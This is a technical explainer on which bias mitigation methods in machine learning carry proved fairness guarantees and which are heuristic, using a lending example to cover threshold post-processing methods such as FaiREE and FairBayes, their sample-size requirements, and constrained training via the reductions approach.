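# Fairness guarantees of bias mitigation methods: which are proved, which are heuristic, and how to tell

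## What a fairness guarantee says

Bias mitigation methods change a machine-learning model's training data, training process or outputs to reduce a measured disparity between groups, such as a difference between the loan approval rates of women and men. Some of these methods come with a fairness guarantee, a proved statement that a named disparity stays within a bound when stated conditions hold. The rest are heuristic methods, which often reduce a disparity in tests, but nobody has proved a bound on what remains.

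Researchers and vendors use "fair" for both methods with proved guarantees and heuristic ones, and a guarantee about one disparity under one set of conditions can look much like a guarantee about another. A small example is enough to introduce the few definitions needed to tell them apart.

### A lender, a threshold and two groups

A lender wants to know which applicants will repay a loan. A model computes a score between 0 and 1 from each applicant's record (income, debts, payment history), and the lender approves everyone who scores above a threshold, say 0.5. The true label Y is 1 for an applicant who would repay and 0 for one who would default. The prediction Ŷ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. A protected attribute A, such as sex or race, divides the applicants into two groups. *FaiREE* (Li, Zou and Zhang, 2022) uses this set-up of scores, thresholds and groups for classification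 in general. It also fits hiring, where Y = 1 means good job performance and Ŷ = 1 means an offer.

Suppose the lender has records on 300 people and, unrealistically, knows the true label even of those whom the model would refuse.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Would repay (Y = 1) | 120 | 40 |
| Would repay, and the model approves | 96 | 28 |
| Would default (Y = 0) | 80 | 60 |
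| Would default, and the model approves | 24 | 15 |
| All approvals | 120 | 43 |

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2)

Some authors, including Ferrara (2026) in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, call demographic parity "statistical parity". The model approves 60% of group 1 and 43% of group 2, so the demographic parity gap is 0.17.

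Equal opportunity concerns only the people who would repay. It requires equal true positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 2)

The true positive rates are 96/120 = 0.80 and 28/40 = 0.70, so the equal opportunity gap is 0.10. Equalized odds adds the requirement that the false positive rates, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = g), match. These are 24/80 = 0.30 and 15/60 = 0.25, a gap of 0.05. A guarantee of equalized odds has to bound both gaps. Li and colleagues take the two definitions from a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro.

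The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, here 0.43/0.60, or about 0.72. Under the long-standing four-fifths rule for US employment (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), federal enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The model's ratio would fall below that threshold if the table described job applicants instead of borrowers.

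The rule now has weak legal support. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, and in June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that those guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The government's personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, planned to rescind the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and the change taking effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Title VII's provisions on disparate impact remain in force, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue under them.

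A model can be fair by one of these measures and unfair by another. Suppose the lender lowers the threshold for group 2 until the model approves 32 of the 40 people who would repay and 18 of the 60 who would default. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.30, so equalized odds holds exactly. But the lender approves 60% of group 1 and only 50% of group 2, a demographic parity gap of 0.10, because a smaller share of group 2 would repay. A bound on the demographic parity gap also doesn't guarantee an impact ratio close to 1. Selection rates of 10% and 5% have a gap of only 0.05 but a ratio of 0.5.

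### Data, training and outputs

Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, sort methods in the usual way, by where they intervene. Pre-processing changes the data. The lender could reweight its past records, for example, or transform them to carry less information about group membership. In-processing changes the training, typically by adding a fairness constraint or a penalty to the objective that the model minimises. Post-processing leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts its outputs, for example by giving each group its own threshold.

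Where a method intervenes affects what a proof has to cover. If the method alters the data, the proof must cover whatever model someone later trains on them. If it is a post-processing rule, the proof only has to cover finished scores. This is how Hou and Zhang obtain a result that holds for any underlying classifier, because with two groups their algorithm has only one number to choose, however complicated the model that produced the scores.

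### The parts of one guarantee

The equal opportunity gap of 0.10 in the table was measured on 300 people, but the lender will use the model on others. Group 2's true positive rate is based on 40 people, and the standard error of the difference between the two rates is about 0.08, so the gap among all potential applicants might be close to zero or above 0.2. Ferrara criticises the common practice of comparing one such number with a fixed cut-off like four-fifths, because it produces false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones.

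A guarantee that reaches past the sample usually has this form:

P( U(f̂) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here f̂ is the model the method returns and U is its disparity. The tolerance α is the largest disparity the guarantee allows, and δ is the failure probability. With α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the method has at least a 95% chance of returning a model whose disparity is at most 0.10. Hou and Zhang call this requirement the (α, δ)-fairness constraint. Most of the terms in this plain-English version need more precise definitions.

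U measures one particular disparity between particular groups. A bound on the equal opportunity gap does not bound the demographic parity gap, as the adjusted lending model showed. A theorem about women and men does not bound the gap between older and younger women, or guarantee anything about how the lender treats any single person. Some methods handle more than two groups, but the user still has to name the groups in advance and have data that record group membership.

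The disparity in the formula is the disparity in the population rather than in the lender's data. This makes the guarantee useful because it also covers applicants the lender has never seen, but only if they come from the same population as the data.

The probability is taken over the random draw of the data and any randomness inside the algorithm. If a hundred lenders each ran the same method on their own sample from the same population, on average at least 95 would get a model within the tolerance. This does not mean that 95% of applicants receive equal treatment, and the formula does not limit how far the other lenders' models may exceed the tolerance. The chance of failure also grows with repeated refitting, so a lender that refits its model on fresh data twenty times, with δ = 0.05 each time, may have up to a 64% chance of exceeding the tolerance at least once.

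A fairness guarantee also depends on which data are assumed to be random. Hou and Zhang's fairness theorem assumes that the original score model is fixed and independent of the records used to set the adjustment. The theorem therefore doesn't apply if a lender trains the score model and tunes the thresholds on the same records.

A guarantee also depends on assumptions. The most common is that the data are independent draws from one population. This means that every record comes from the same probability distribution, which is also the distribution of future applicants, and that no record carries information about another once that distribution is known. Records from a decade ago, or many records from the same households, may not satisfy this assumption, and the lender could not tell from the formula. A guarantee described as "distribution-free" holds whatever the shape of the distribution,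 but it usually still requires independent draws.

There may be a minimum sample size as well. Li and colleagues assume independent draws within each combination of label and group and, for equal opportunity, require each group to contain at least

log(δ/2) / log(1 − α)

people with Y = 1, rounded up. For α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05 this comes to 36, and the lender's 40 creditworthy applicants in group 2 would just suffice. But that figure applies to one candidate pair of thresholds. The algorithm picks the candidate with the lowest estimated error, and to cover the pick the theorem divides δ by the number of candidates. With ten candidates the minimum rises to 57, and the lender has too few.

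Methods of this kind meet the bound by leaving room for sampling error. Hou and Zhang adjust the model until the gap measured on the data is at most α − ε, where the margin ε shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log(1/δ)/n) as the sample size n grows. If the measured gap and the true gap differ by at most ε, the true gap is at most α. However, the constants are so large that, for α = 0.08 and a failure probability of 0.05, their formula for equal opportunity requires about 89 million people with Y = 1 in each group before the theorem applies. They did not try to find the tightest margin, and their simulations, which used 1,000 records for the adjustment, used a margin far smaller than the theorem's.

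The theorem does not cover the version they ran. In 100 simulated runs at a tolerance of 0.08, with a classifier without access to the protected attribute, the 95th percentile of the measured gap was 0.091. That is slightly more than the formula allows, though some of the excess may be noise from measuring the gap on 5,000 test records.

### Kinds of claim, from strongest to weakest

A finite-sample guarantee is the strongest fairness claim that papers make. Its formula holds at the lender's actual sample size, provided that size meets the stated minimum. The theorems of Li and colleagues and of Hou and Zhang are both finite-sample and distribution-free.

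An asymptotic guarantee replaces α with α plus a term that goes to zero as the sample grows. It doesn't bound that term at 1,000 records, where the term can be large. In the simulations just described, Hou and Zhang also ran a method called modification with bias scores, whose guarantee is asymptotic. At the same tolerance of 0.08, its average gap was 0.082. Because a lender has only one dataset, not a hundred to average over, the 95th percentile also matters, and it was 0.157.

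A result that holds only if the distribution is known exactly is weaker still. Such a theorem typically gives a formula for the most accurate thresholds within the tolerance, based on the true probability that each kind of applicant repays. No lender knows those probabilities, so in practice people use estimates, which the proof does not cover. FairBayes, a method of this type, had an average equal opportunity gap of 0.117 at a tolerance of 0.08 when Li and colleagues tested it on 1,000 simulated records. On records from a second simulated distribution, the average was 0.251.

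Other methods enforce the constraint on the training data and prove nothing about people outside it. The lender can always move group 2's threshold until the gap in its own table is almost zero, but this only establishes a small gap for the 300 people in the table. Hou and Zhang note that solving the constrained problem on the sample does not guarantee (α, δ)-fairness, which is why they need the margin ε.

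A tunable penalty gives no stated limit even on the sample gap. The developer minimises prediction error plus λ times a measure of disparity. Raising λ usually reduces the disparity, but no value of λ corresponds to a known bound. The penalty may also act on a surrogate, an easier mathematical condition that replaces the real one during training. Li and colleagues similarly criticise methods that relax the fairness condition into a more tractable one, because these methods generally have no guarantee on how well the output satisfies the original condition.

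The last kind of claim is an average improvement on benchmarks, where developers report how much their method reduced the disparity on several public datasets. This is evidence, sometimes good evidence, about those datasets and others like them.

The ranking reflects what has been proved about each method, and it does not predict which method will leave the smaller gap on a given dataset. Li and colleagues tested their own method, FaiREE, on the 45,222 records of the Adult census data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 and the protected attribute is gender. They compared it with other methods, including reject-option classification, a heuristic that reassigns decisions close to the threshold in favour of the disadvantaged group. Over 500 random splits of the data, the average equal opportunity gap was 0.066 for FaiREE with a tolerance of 0.14 and 0.031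 for reject-option classification.

FaiREE's average of 0.066 was well within its guarantee, which only sets an upper limit of 0.14. Setting the tolerance to 0.07 lowered the average to 0.034, still slightly above that of the heuristic, reject-option classification. But FaiREE did better on the bad draws, with a 95th percentile of 0.065 compared with 0.097 for reject-option classification.

The small gap of the heuristic, reject-option classification, also came with lower accuracy, 0.691 against about 0.845 for FaiREE. A rule that predicts a low income for everybody would be right about 75% of the time on these data, and its equal opportunity gap would be exactly zero. But on the first of the two simulated distributions, reject-option classification had a larger average gap than FaiREE, 0.255 against 0.063 with FaiREE's tolerance set at 0.16.

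## Adjusting decision thresholds by group

The lender can close the equal opportunity gap in its table by lowering the threshold for group 2. Post-processing methods of this kind differ mainly in whether a small gap in the table also means a small gap among future applicants.

### Reaching equalized odds exactly

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, start from a finished yes-or-no prediction and look for a new decision that depends only on this prediction, the applicant's group and possibly a coin flip. They describe each group by the pair (false positive rate, true positive rate). In the lender's table, group 1 is at (0.30, 0.80) and group 2 is at (0.25, 0.70).

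The lender can move these points without changing the model. Refusing everybody gives (0, 0), approving everybody gives (1, 1), and reversing every decision in group 1 gives (0.70, 0.20). The lender can reach the points in between by choosing at random among these policies and the model's own decisions. If the lender follows the model with probability p and otherwise refuses, group 1's rates become 0.30p and 0.80p, because the random choice is unrelated to whether the applicant would repay. For each group, the lender can therefore reach exactly the points on or inside the parallelogram with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1), the model's own point and the reversed point.

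Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so the lender needs a point that lies in both figures. One always exists, because both figures contain the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the decision ignores the model. The lender picks the shared point with the smallest expected loss. Hardt and colleagues show that finding this point is a linear program in four variables, the probabilities of approval for each combination of prediction and group.

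If both kinds of mistake count equally, the best shared point for the lender is about (0.265, 0.706). To reach it, the lender randomly refuses 2 in 17 of the group 1 applicants whom the model approves, and randomly approves 1 in 51 of the group 2 applicants whom the model refuses. Equalized odds then holds exactly in the table, but almost entirely because the lender treats group 1 worse. Group 1's true positive rate falls from 0.80 to 0.71, while group 2's hardly rises. The share of wrong decisions increases from 25% to 28%.

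A score contains more information than a yes-or-no prediction and usually allows a better solution. Each possible threshold gives a group one pair of rates, and these pairs form the group's ROC curve. If the two groups' curves cross at a useful point, one plain threshold per group is enough to give both groups the same rates. In the lender's case, a lower threshold moved group 2 to (0.30, 0.80), the rates group 1 already had. With these thresholds, 74 of the 300 decisions are wrong, one fewer than with the original model.

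More often the curves don't cross at a useful point, and Hardt and colleagues then mix two thresholds within a group. Applicants above the higher threshold get a loan, applicants below the lower one don't, and those in between get one with a fixed probability. Suppose the lower threshold gives false and true positive rates of (0.40, 0.90) and the higher one gives (0.20, 0.60). Approving applicants in between with probability 0.5 then gives the midpoint, (0.30, 0.75). By changing the probability and the pair of thresholds, the lender can reach any point under the curve and above the diagonal, so it can always give both groups the same rates.

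### An equal opportunity example

Equal opportunity is easier because the lender has to match only one rate. With a finely graded score it can choose any true positive rate as the target and find the threshold in each group that produces it, with no coin flips. Three possible targets for the lender's 300 applicants look like this:

| Common true positive rate | Threshold, group 1 | Threshold, group 2 | Good borrowers refused | Defaulters approved | All mistakes |
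|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 36 + 12 = 48 | 16 + 15 = 31 | 79 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 24 + 8 = 32 | 24 + 18 = 42 | 74 |
| 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 12 + 4 = 16 | 36 + 30 = 66 | 82 |

Every row has an equal opportunity gap of zero. A lender that minimizes the number of mistakes would choose 0.80, which gives group 2 a lower threshold and more loans. However, a default usually costs more than a missed customer. If it costs three times as much, the totals become 141, 158 and 214, and the best choice is 0.70. Group 2 then keeps its old threshold, and the gap closes only because group 1's threshold rises. A bound on the gap allows either outcome, so anyone who cares about access to loans also has to look at the rates themselves.

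### The objection to coin flips

Randomized decisions are hard to defend to the people they affect. Two applicants from the same group with identical records can get different answers, and the lender can't give the refused applicant a reason for the difference. In the equalized odds example, about 11 of the 96 good borrowers the model approves in group 1 would lose their loan by chance. A refused applicant might also reapply until a random draw goes their way.

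A lottery between two nearby thresholds can be defended because it only affects applicants who score between them, and a plain threshold is arbitrary too, since it separates people whose chances of repaying are almost the same. This defense doesn't apply when the lottery starts from yes-or-no predictions, because the best applicant in group 1 is then as likely to lose a loan as the weakest one the model approves. The lender can usually avoid the lottery by accepting a small gap between groups instead of requiring zero, and the finite-sample methods described below produce ordinary thresholds.

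### Exact only for a known distribution

To calculate the right probabilities, the lender needs the joint distribution of prediction, group and true label, which is eight numbers for two groups and yes-or-no predictions. Hardt and colleagues argue that samples estimate these numbers very accurately when the groups and labels are reasonably balanced, so they ignore sampling error and assume the distribution is known. Their theorem is exact under this assumption. But the table includes only 40 creditworthy people from group 2, so the lender's decisions satisfy equalized odds in the table but only roughly among future applicants.

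Li and colleagues measured the gaps in error rates that equalized odds post-processing leaves between groups. On 1,000 simulated records, the true positive rates differed by 0.061 on average, with a 95th percentile of 0.146, and the false positive rates differed by 0.051 on average. Calibrated equalized odds, a variant included in some fairness toolkits, left a larger average gap of 0.132 in true positive rates. On the German Credit data, which also has 1,000 records, the original method left average gaps of 0.078 in true positive rates and 0.109 in false positive rates. Some of this is noise, since only 200 of those records were available for testing. On the much larger Adult data, the average gap in true positive rates was still 0.043.

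### How FaiREE chooses its thresholds

FaiREE, Li and colleagues' method, doesn't assume a known distribution. It calculates how far the sample rates may be from the true ones and keeps only thresholds that meet the fairness constraint after allowing for that uncertainty.

The lender first uses the model to score records that were not used to train it. It splits the scores into four lists, one for each combination of label and group, and sorts each list. For equal opportunity, the thresholds come from the two lists of people who would repay. If the threshold is the k-th lowest score in a list of n, the lender refuses k of those n people and approves the rest.

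The lender knows how the share of all creditworthy applicants who would fall below this threshold varies from sample to sample, though not the share itself. If the scores have no ties, the share follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, whatever the distribution of the scores, which makes the guarantee distribution-free. This holds because replacing each score with the fraction of the population that has a lower score gives numbers uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the k-th lowest of n uniform numbers always has this Beta distribution.

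With the thresholds that close the gap in the lender's table, the lender refuses 24 of the 120 creditworthy people in group 1 and 8 of the 40 in group 2. By the Beta formula, both true positive rates are probably close to 0.80, with standard deviations of about 0.04 and 0.06. The chance that they differ by more than 0.10 is about 16%. FaiREE therefore rejects this pair of thresholds at α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, even though the measured gap is zero.

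FaiREE repeats the calculation for other pairs of thresholds and keeps those whose chance of exceeding α is at most δ as the candidate set. With the lender's small groups, only pairs near the ends of the lists remain, because rates close to 0 or 1 vary less between samples. These pairs approve either more than about 90% of creditworthy applicants in both groups or fewer than about 10% in both.

In its last step, FaiREE uses all four lists to estimate each candidate's error rate and returns the candidate with the lowest estimate. Checking every pair of thresholds can be slow, so Li and colleagues also offer a shortcut that pairs each threshold in one group with only one in the other, using a formula for the most accurate fair thresholds.

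### What the minimum sample size ensures

FaiREE's minimum number of creditworthy people per group, log(δ/2)/log(1 − α), comes from the most extreme pair of thresholds, where the lender sets each group's threshold at the highest score in its list. The true gap can then exceed α only if more than a share α of creditworthy applicants in one of the groups would score above that group's threshold. The chance that all n people in a group's list fall below the top share α is (1 − α)ⁿ. With two groups, the probability of failure is therefore at most 2(1 − α)ⁿ, and requiring this to be no more than δ gives the formula.

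For α = δ = 0.05, the minimum is 72 creditworthy applicants per group. With exactly 72 in each group, the Beta formula admits only two pairs of thresholds. One approves none of the 72 in either group, and the other approves 71 of the 72 in both. The minimum is based on the first pair, so it ensures that a candidate exists, but a lender could get an equally fair result without any data by refusing everybody. Each group would need about 490 creditworthy applicants for thresholds that approve 80% of them to qualify.

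Other fairness measures have similar minimums. Demographic parity also needs 72 people per group at these settings, but they can have either label. Equalized odds needs 86 in each of the four combinations of label and group. Even with far more data than the minimum, the useful thresholds may not qualify. When Li and colleagues ran the equalized odds version on the Adult data with a tolerance of 0.07, the average gap in true positive rates was 0.002, but the accuracy was only 51.2%, far below the 75% or so from predicting a low income for everybody.

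### Whether the guarantee survives the selection step

The Beta calculation covers one pair of thresholds fixed in advance, whereas FaiREE uses the same data to pick the best of many pairs. If each of M candidates has a failure probability of δ, the chance that at least one exceeds the tolerance may be as high as Mδ, and FaiREE might pick that one. The final theorem of Li and colleagues therefore divides the failure probability by the number of candidates.

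With 1,000 candidate pairs, and with α and the overall failure probability both at 0.05, the minimum rises from 72 to 207 per group. M should count every pair the selection could have reached. A lender that uses the shortcut can't count only the pairs left at the end, because the shortcut uses the same scores to pick them.

Another version of the theorem, in the paper's appendix, leaves δ undivided and gives a success probability of (1 − δ)ᴹ. For δ = 0.05 and 100 candidates, this is 0.6%, too low to be a useful guarantee. Reporting that FaiREE ran with "δ = 0.05" is therefore ambiguous without a note on whether δ was divided by the number of candidates. The lender could also choose a pair using some of its records and test it on the rest.

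### FairBayes and FaiREE at 1,000 records

FairBayes, by Xianli Zeng, Edgar Dobriban and Guang Cheng, starts from the formula that FaiREE reuses for its shortcut. Without a fairness constraint, the most accurate rule approves everyone whose probability of repaying is above 1/2. If group 1 has the higher true positive rate, the formula raises its threshold to s₁/(2s₁ − t) and lowers group 2's to s₂/(2s₂ + t). Here s₁ and s₂ are the fractions of all applicants who are creditworthy and belong to groups 1 and 2, and t is just large enough to bring the gap down to α. In the lender's table s₁ is 0.40 and s₂ is 0.13, so t = 0.05 would give thresholds of 0.53 and 0.42. The smaller group's threshold moves further because the change affects fewer people.

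As mentioned earlier, the proof doesn't cover the estimated probabilities that people use in practice. Li and colleagues compared the two methods on 1,000 records from a simulated distribution with many extreme values:

| Tolerance | FairBayes, average gap | FairBayes, 95th percentile | FaiREE, average gap | FaiREE, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.117 | 0.265 | 0.028 | 0.073 |
| 0.12 | 0.149 | 0.297 | 0.046 | 0.115 |
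| 0.16 | 0.170 | 0.316 | 0.063 | 0.157 |

FairBayes exceeded the tolerance even on average. On a second simulated distribution with a tolerance of 0.08, the 95th percentile of its gap was 0.676, compared with 0.075 for FaiREE. A larger sample may not fix this, because the estimated probabilities can be wrong for other reasons, such as a poorly chosen model. On the Adult data, FairBayes had an average gap of 0.107 at a tolerance of 0.07.

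FaiREE's 95th percentiles are all just below the tolerance. Dividing δ by hundreds of candidates should have put them much further below it, so these runs probably used an undivided δ. If so, they are good evidence that the method works on these distributions, but they don't test the version that the final theorem covers.

FaiREE's advantage is less impressive when accuracy is taken into account. In the first simulation, at a tolerance of 0.08, its accuracy was 0.621, compared with 0.663 for FairBayes and about 0.61 for predicting the more common label for everybody. At a tolerance of 0.16, FaiREE's accuracy rose to 0.669, while FairBayes's fell to 0.646. Loosening the constraint should never make the best classifier less accurate, so this fall is another sign that the estimated probabilities were inaccurate.

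### Guarantees that hold only in the limit

Hou and Zhang compared their method with four recent alternatives and found that none of the four has a finite-sample, distribution-free guarantee. The four are modification with bias scores, by Wenlong Chen, Yegor Klochkov and Yang Liu; two methods by Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, one of which is called the fair plug-in rule; and a method by Ruicheng Xian and Han Zhao. Hou and Zhang describe all four as fair only asymptotically, but they also write in one place that the paper on the fair plug-in rule offers no theoretical guarantee. Their table omits FaiREE, even though Linjun Zhang co-wrote both papers.

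The fair plug-in rule can miss its target at ordinary sample sizes. It calculates the gap in true positive rates from estimated probabilities instead of counting how many creditworthy people in each group it approves, so any error in the estimates directly affects the measured gap. In simulations with 1,000 records for the adjustment and a tolerance of 0.08, the true positive rates it produced differed by 0.112 on average, with a 95th percentile of 0.252. Hou and Zhang's method, which uses counts, had an average difference of 0.035 and a 95th percentile of 0.078.

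The guarantee of Xian and Zhao's method depends on the model's multicalibration error. If a model is calibrated, 70% of applicants with a score of 0.7 repay. Multicalibration requires this within each of several groups too. The error matters whenever a method uses predicted probabilities in place of observed labels. Suppose 100 approved applicants in group 2 have a score of 0.7 but only 55 of them would repay. The method counts 70 good borrowers, so it calculates the wrong true positive rate, and more data of the same kind won't correct it. A lender who wants to rely on such a guarantee must first bound the calibration error in each group, which requires labelled data.

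Demographic parity doesn't need this assumption, because it depends only on how many people the lender approves from each group. *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) uses this in an earlier method for any number of groups and classes. For a yes-or-no decision, the lender chooses approval rates for the groups that are at most α apart, for example 57% and 47%. It then approves the highest-scoring applicants in each group up to that group's rate, breaking ties at the cut-off at random.

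The gap is then at most α for any score, even a useless one, as long as the lender knows each group's score distribution. Xian and colleagues also prove that no classifier within the tolerance makes fewer mistakes if the scores are the true probabilities. If they are not, the extra error is bounded by a term that grows with the average distance between the scores and the true probabilities. A bad model therefore reduces accuracy without affecting the demographic parity guarantee. In practice, though, the lender has to estimate the score distributions, and sampling error can push the gap above α.

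### Decisions without access to group membership

All the thresholds above are group-aware, meaning the lender looks at an applicant's group before deciding. This is often illegal in the United States, where treating someone differently because of a protected attribute is disparate treatment, even if the purpose is to reduce a disparity. Since 1991, Title VII has expressly prohibited employers from using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes on employment-related tests. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars discrimination by race or sex in lending, so the lender's two thresholds would probably be unlawful too. Hou and Zhang cite the Supreme Court's ban on using race in college admissions and note that contracts can impose similar restrictions.

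They therefore also study group-blind decisions, where the developer may use group membership while setting the rule but not when deciding on an applicant. Their rule approves an applicant with record x if

2η̂(x) − 1 > λφ̂(x)

Here η̂(x) is the estimated probability of repaying. φ̂(x) is positive for records that look typical of creditworthy people in group 1, negative for those typical of group 2, and close to zero when the record reveals little about the group. A positive λ makes approval harder when φ̂(x) is positive and easier when it is negative. The algorithm searches for the smallest adjustment that brings the measured gap below the tolerance minus a safety margin.

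The algorithm measures this gap using the groups recorded in the lender's data, not the guesses in φ̂. Wrong guesses therefore mainly reduce accuracy, although if they are too frequent there may be no λ that achieves the tolerance. Wrong group labels in the data would undermine the guarantee, because it applies to the groups as recorded. It is also unclear whether a court would accept a rule that deliberately treats applicants differently according to how much their records resemble those of one sex or race.

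A fairness guarantee can add more error when the method is group-blind. Hou and Zhang prove that in the group-aware case, the best λ never exceeds 1 in size, however small the tolerance α. In the group-blind case, it grows in proportion to 1/α for some distributions. A larger λ magnifies both the sampling error and the error in guessing the group. Their lower bound shows that, in the worst case, no method satisfying the same guarantee can avoid this added error. The lending example shows why. If records reveal little about group membership, the lender can help creditworthy applicants in group 2 only by changing decisions for many people in both groups.

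One of their simulations shows how large the cost can be. It compares the error rates of their algorithm with those of the best possible classifier at each tolerance:

| Tolerance | Best possible, group-aware | Best possible, group-blind | Algorithm, group-aware | Algorithm, group-blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.161 | 0.263 | 0.183 | 0.312 |
| 0.14 | 0.157 | 0.235 | 0.175 | 0.286 |
| 0.20 | 0.155 | 0.217 | 0.170 | 0.253 |

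Tightening the tolerance from 0.20 to 0.08 hardly changes the error of the best group-aware classifier but adds almost five percentage points to the error of the best group-blind one. Better training or more data can't remove this difference, because it remains even when the distribution is known.

On the Adult data, however, Hou and Zhang found that group-blind and group-aware decisions both had an error rate of about 15% at every tolerance from 0.04 to 0.10. This may be because the original gap was small and because details such as marital status help reveal a person's gender. But the 95th percentile of the gap exceeded the tolerance at every setting. At a tolerance of 0.04, it was 0.059 for group-blind decisions and 0.060 for group-aware ones. Test noise may explain part of this, but these runs also used a smaller safety margin than the one in the theorem.

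## Training a model under a fairness constraint

Training under a fairness constraint is another way to reduce a disparity without looking up an applicant's group at decision time. But ordinary training code minimises prediction error and cannot also keep the disparity below a limit.

### A game between a learner and a price-setter

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, solve this by turning the constrained problem into a series of ordinary ones. Their version of demographic parity compares each group's approval rate with the overall rate. In the lender's table the overall rate is 54%, so group 1 is about 6 percentage points above it and group 2 is 11 points below. The method puts a price on each such difference and minimises

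L = error + Σ λₖ(dₖ − c)

Here dₖ is how far a group is above or below the overall rate, c is the tolerance, and λₖ is the multiplier on the constraint. The learner chooses a model that makes L small, while a second player chooses multipliers that make L large and whose sum is at most B.

Once the prices are fixed, the learner has an ordinary weighted classification problem. Suppose the price on group 2's shortfall is 0.1. Approving someone in group 2 narrows the shortfall, while approving someone in group 1 raises the overall rate and widens it. Because group 1 is twice as large, this works out as a surcharge of 0.1 on each approval in group 1 and a discount of 0.2 in group 2. An ordinary mistake costs 1, so the training code should weight the records as follows:

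| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Group 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

If the model can use group membership and correctly estimates the probability of repayment, the best response is a threshold of 0.55 for group 1 and 0.40 for group 2. If it can't use group membership, it applies a lower threshold to records that look typical of group 2.

After each round, the second player raises the penalty on constraints that the new model violates and lowers it on those the model meets, and the learner trains again. The game stops when neither player could gain more than a small amount ν by switching from their average choice so far. The final classifier is a mixture of all the trained models. For each applicant, it picks one at random and uses that model's decision.

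The same procedure works for equal opportunity and equalized odds. It doesn't work for calibration, because the constraints have to refer to sets of people that don't depend on the model. Calibration groups people by their score, and the set of people with a score of 0.7, for example, changes with the model.

### The theorem on error and violation

For demographic parity with two groups, Agarwal and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − 4δ, each group satisfies

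|group's approval rate − overall approval rate| ≤ c + (1 + 2ν)/B + 2ε

These are rates in the population. The mixture's error is at most that of the best mixture within the tolerance c, plus 2ν and a sampling term. The term (1 + 2ν)/B arises because the penalty weights are capped at B, and even at the maximum weight, a learner may achieve a lower total loss by violating the constraint than by satisfying it. Raising B makes this term smaller but requires more rounds.

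The allowance for sampling error, ε, is the sum of

2R + 2/√m + √(ln(2/δ)/(2m))

for the group and the same expression for all applicants, where m is the number of records in each. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the available models can fit random labels.

The theorem assumes that the lender trains with a tolerance of c + ε, so that an unlucky sample doesn't rule out the best fair model. With this looser tolerance, the true difference can exceed c by up to 2ε. The lender could instead tighten the sample constraint, as Hou and Zhang do, but the theorem's accuracy guarantee would no longer apply.

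A useful bound requires a lot of data. For a total failure probability of 5%, δ is 0.0125, and with the lender's 300 records, 2ε for group 2 is 1.13 even if R is zero. Since no difference in rates can exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing. With 100 times as many records, 2ε would be 0.11 plus the contribution of R. For a neural network that can fit any labels on the training records, R is about 1/2, so the bound again guarantees nothing.

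### What ordinary training code does to the conditions

The game is guaranteed to converge only if the learner finds the best possible model for each set of weights, which ordinary training code rarely does. Logistic regression minimises a smooth substitute for the number of mistakes, decision-tree code builds trees greedily, and neural network training can stop at a poor solution. Agarwal and colleagues used logistic regression and boosted trees in their experiments. The method still reduced disparities substantially on test data from four datasets, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this result.

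Software for the method doesn't check this condition. According to its *Mitigation* guide, the open-source toolkit Fairlearn accepts any model that it can train with weights and use for prediction. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on mitigation methods, likewise lists the approach as compatible with any learner that produces scores.

If the solver were always within some κ of the best response, the proof would still hold with ν + κ in place of ν. But nobody knows κ for a typical neural network. The algorithm also uses the same solver to check whether the game has converged, so a poor solver can make the algorithm stop too early.

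*Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) aims to reduce the error of the worst-off group. Both players in its training game use log loss, a convex measure of error that training code can often minimise almost exactly. The guarantee therefore applies to log loss rather than to the rate of wrong decisions. On marketing data from a Portuguese bank, the trade-off between overall and worst-group error had a similar shape under both measures, which is encouraging but only for those data.

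Part of Agarwal and colleagues' proof doesn't depend on the solver. The allowance ε covers every mixture of the available models, so the lender can measure the violation on its training data and add ε. But ε is usually too large for this to help when the sample is small or the model is flexible.

The theorem and practice also differ in the number of training rounds. With a cap of 50 on the Lagrange multipliers and ν = 0.01, the worst-case formula gives about 640 million rounds, while Fairlearn 0.8 stops after 50 by default. This difference matters less than it seems, because the code also searches for the best mixture of the models trained so far and computes how close it is to equilibrium. A user who wants to rely on the theorem should check that number.

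The theorem also applies only if the final classifier stays random. If 40% of the mixture approves a certain kind of applicant, the mixture approves 40% of those applicants, but a majority vote among its models is deterministic and approves none. Fixing the random seed can also remove the randomness. A lender that handles one applicant at a time and resets the same seed for each draws the same model every time, so it applies one deterministic rule.

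### Picking a single model by grid search

For a lender that wants one fixed model, Agarwal and colleagues suggest a grid search, which trains a model at each of a range of penalty values and picks one. For demographic parity with two groups, the search varies only one number, because the penalty added for one group determines the amount subtracted for the other.

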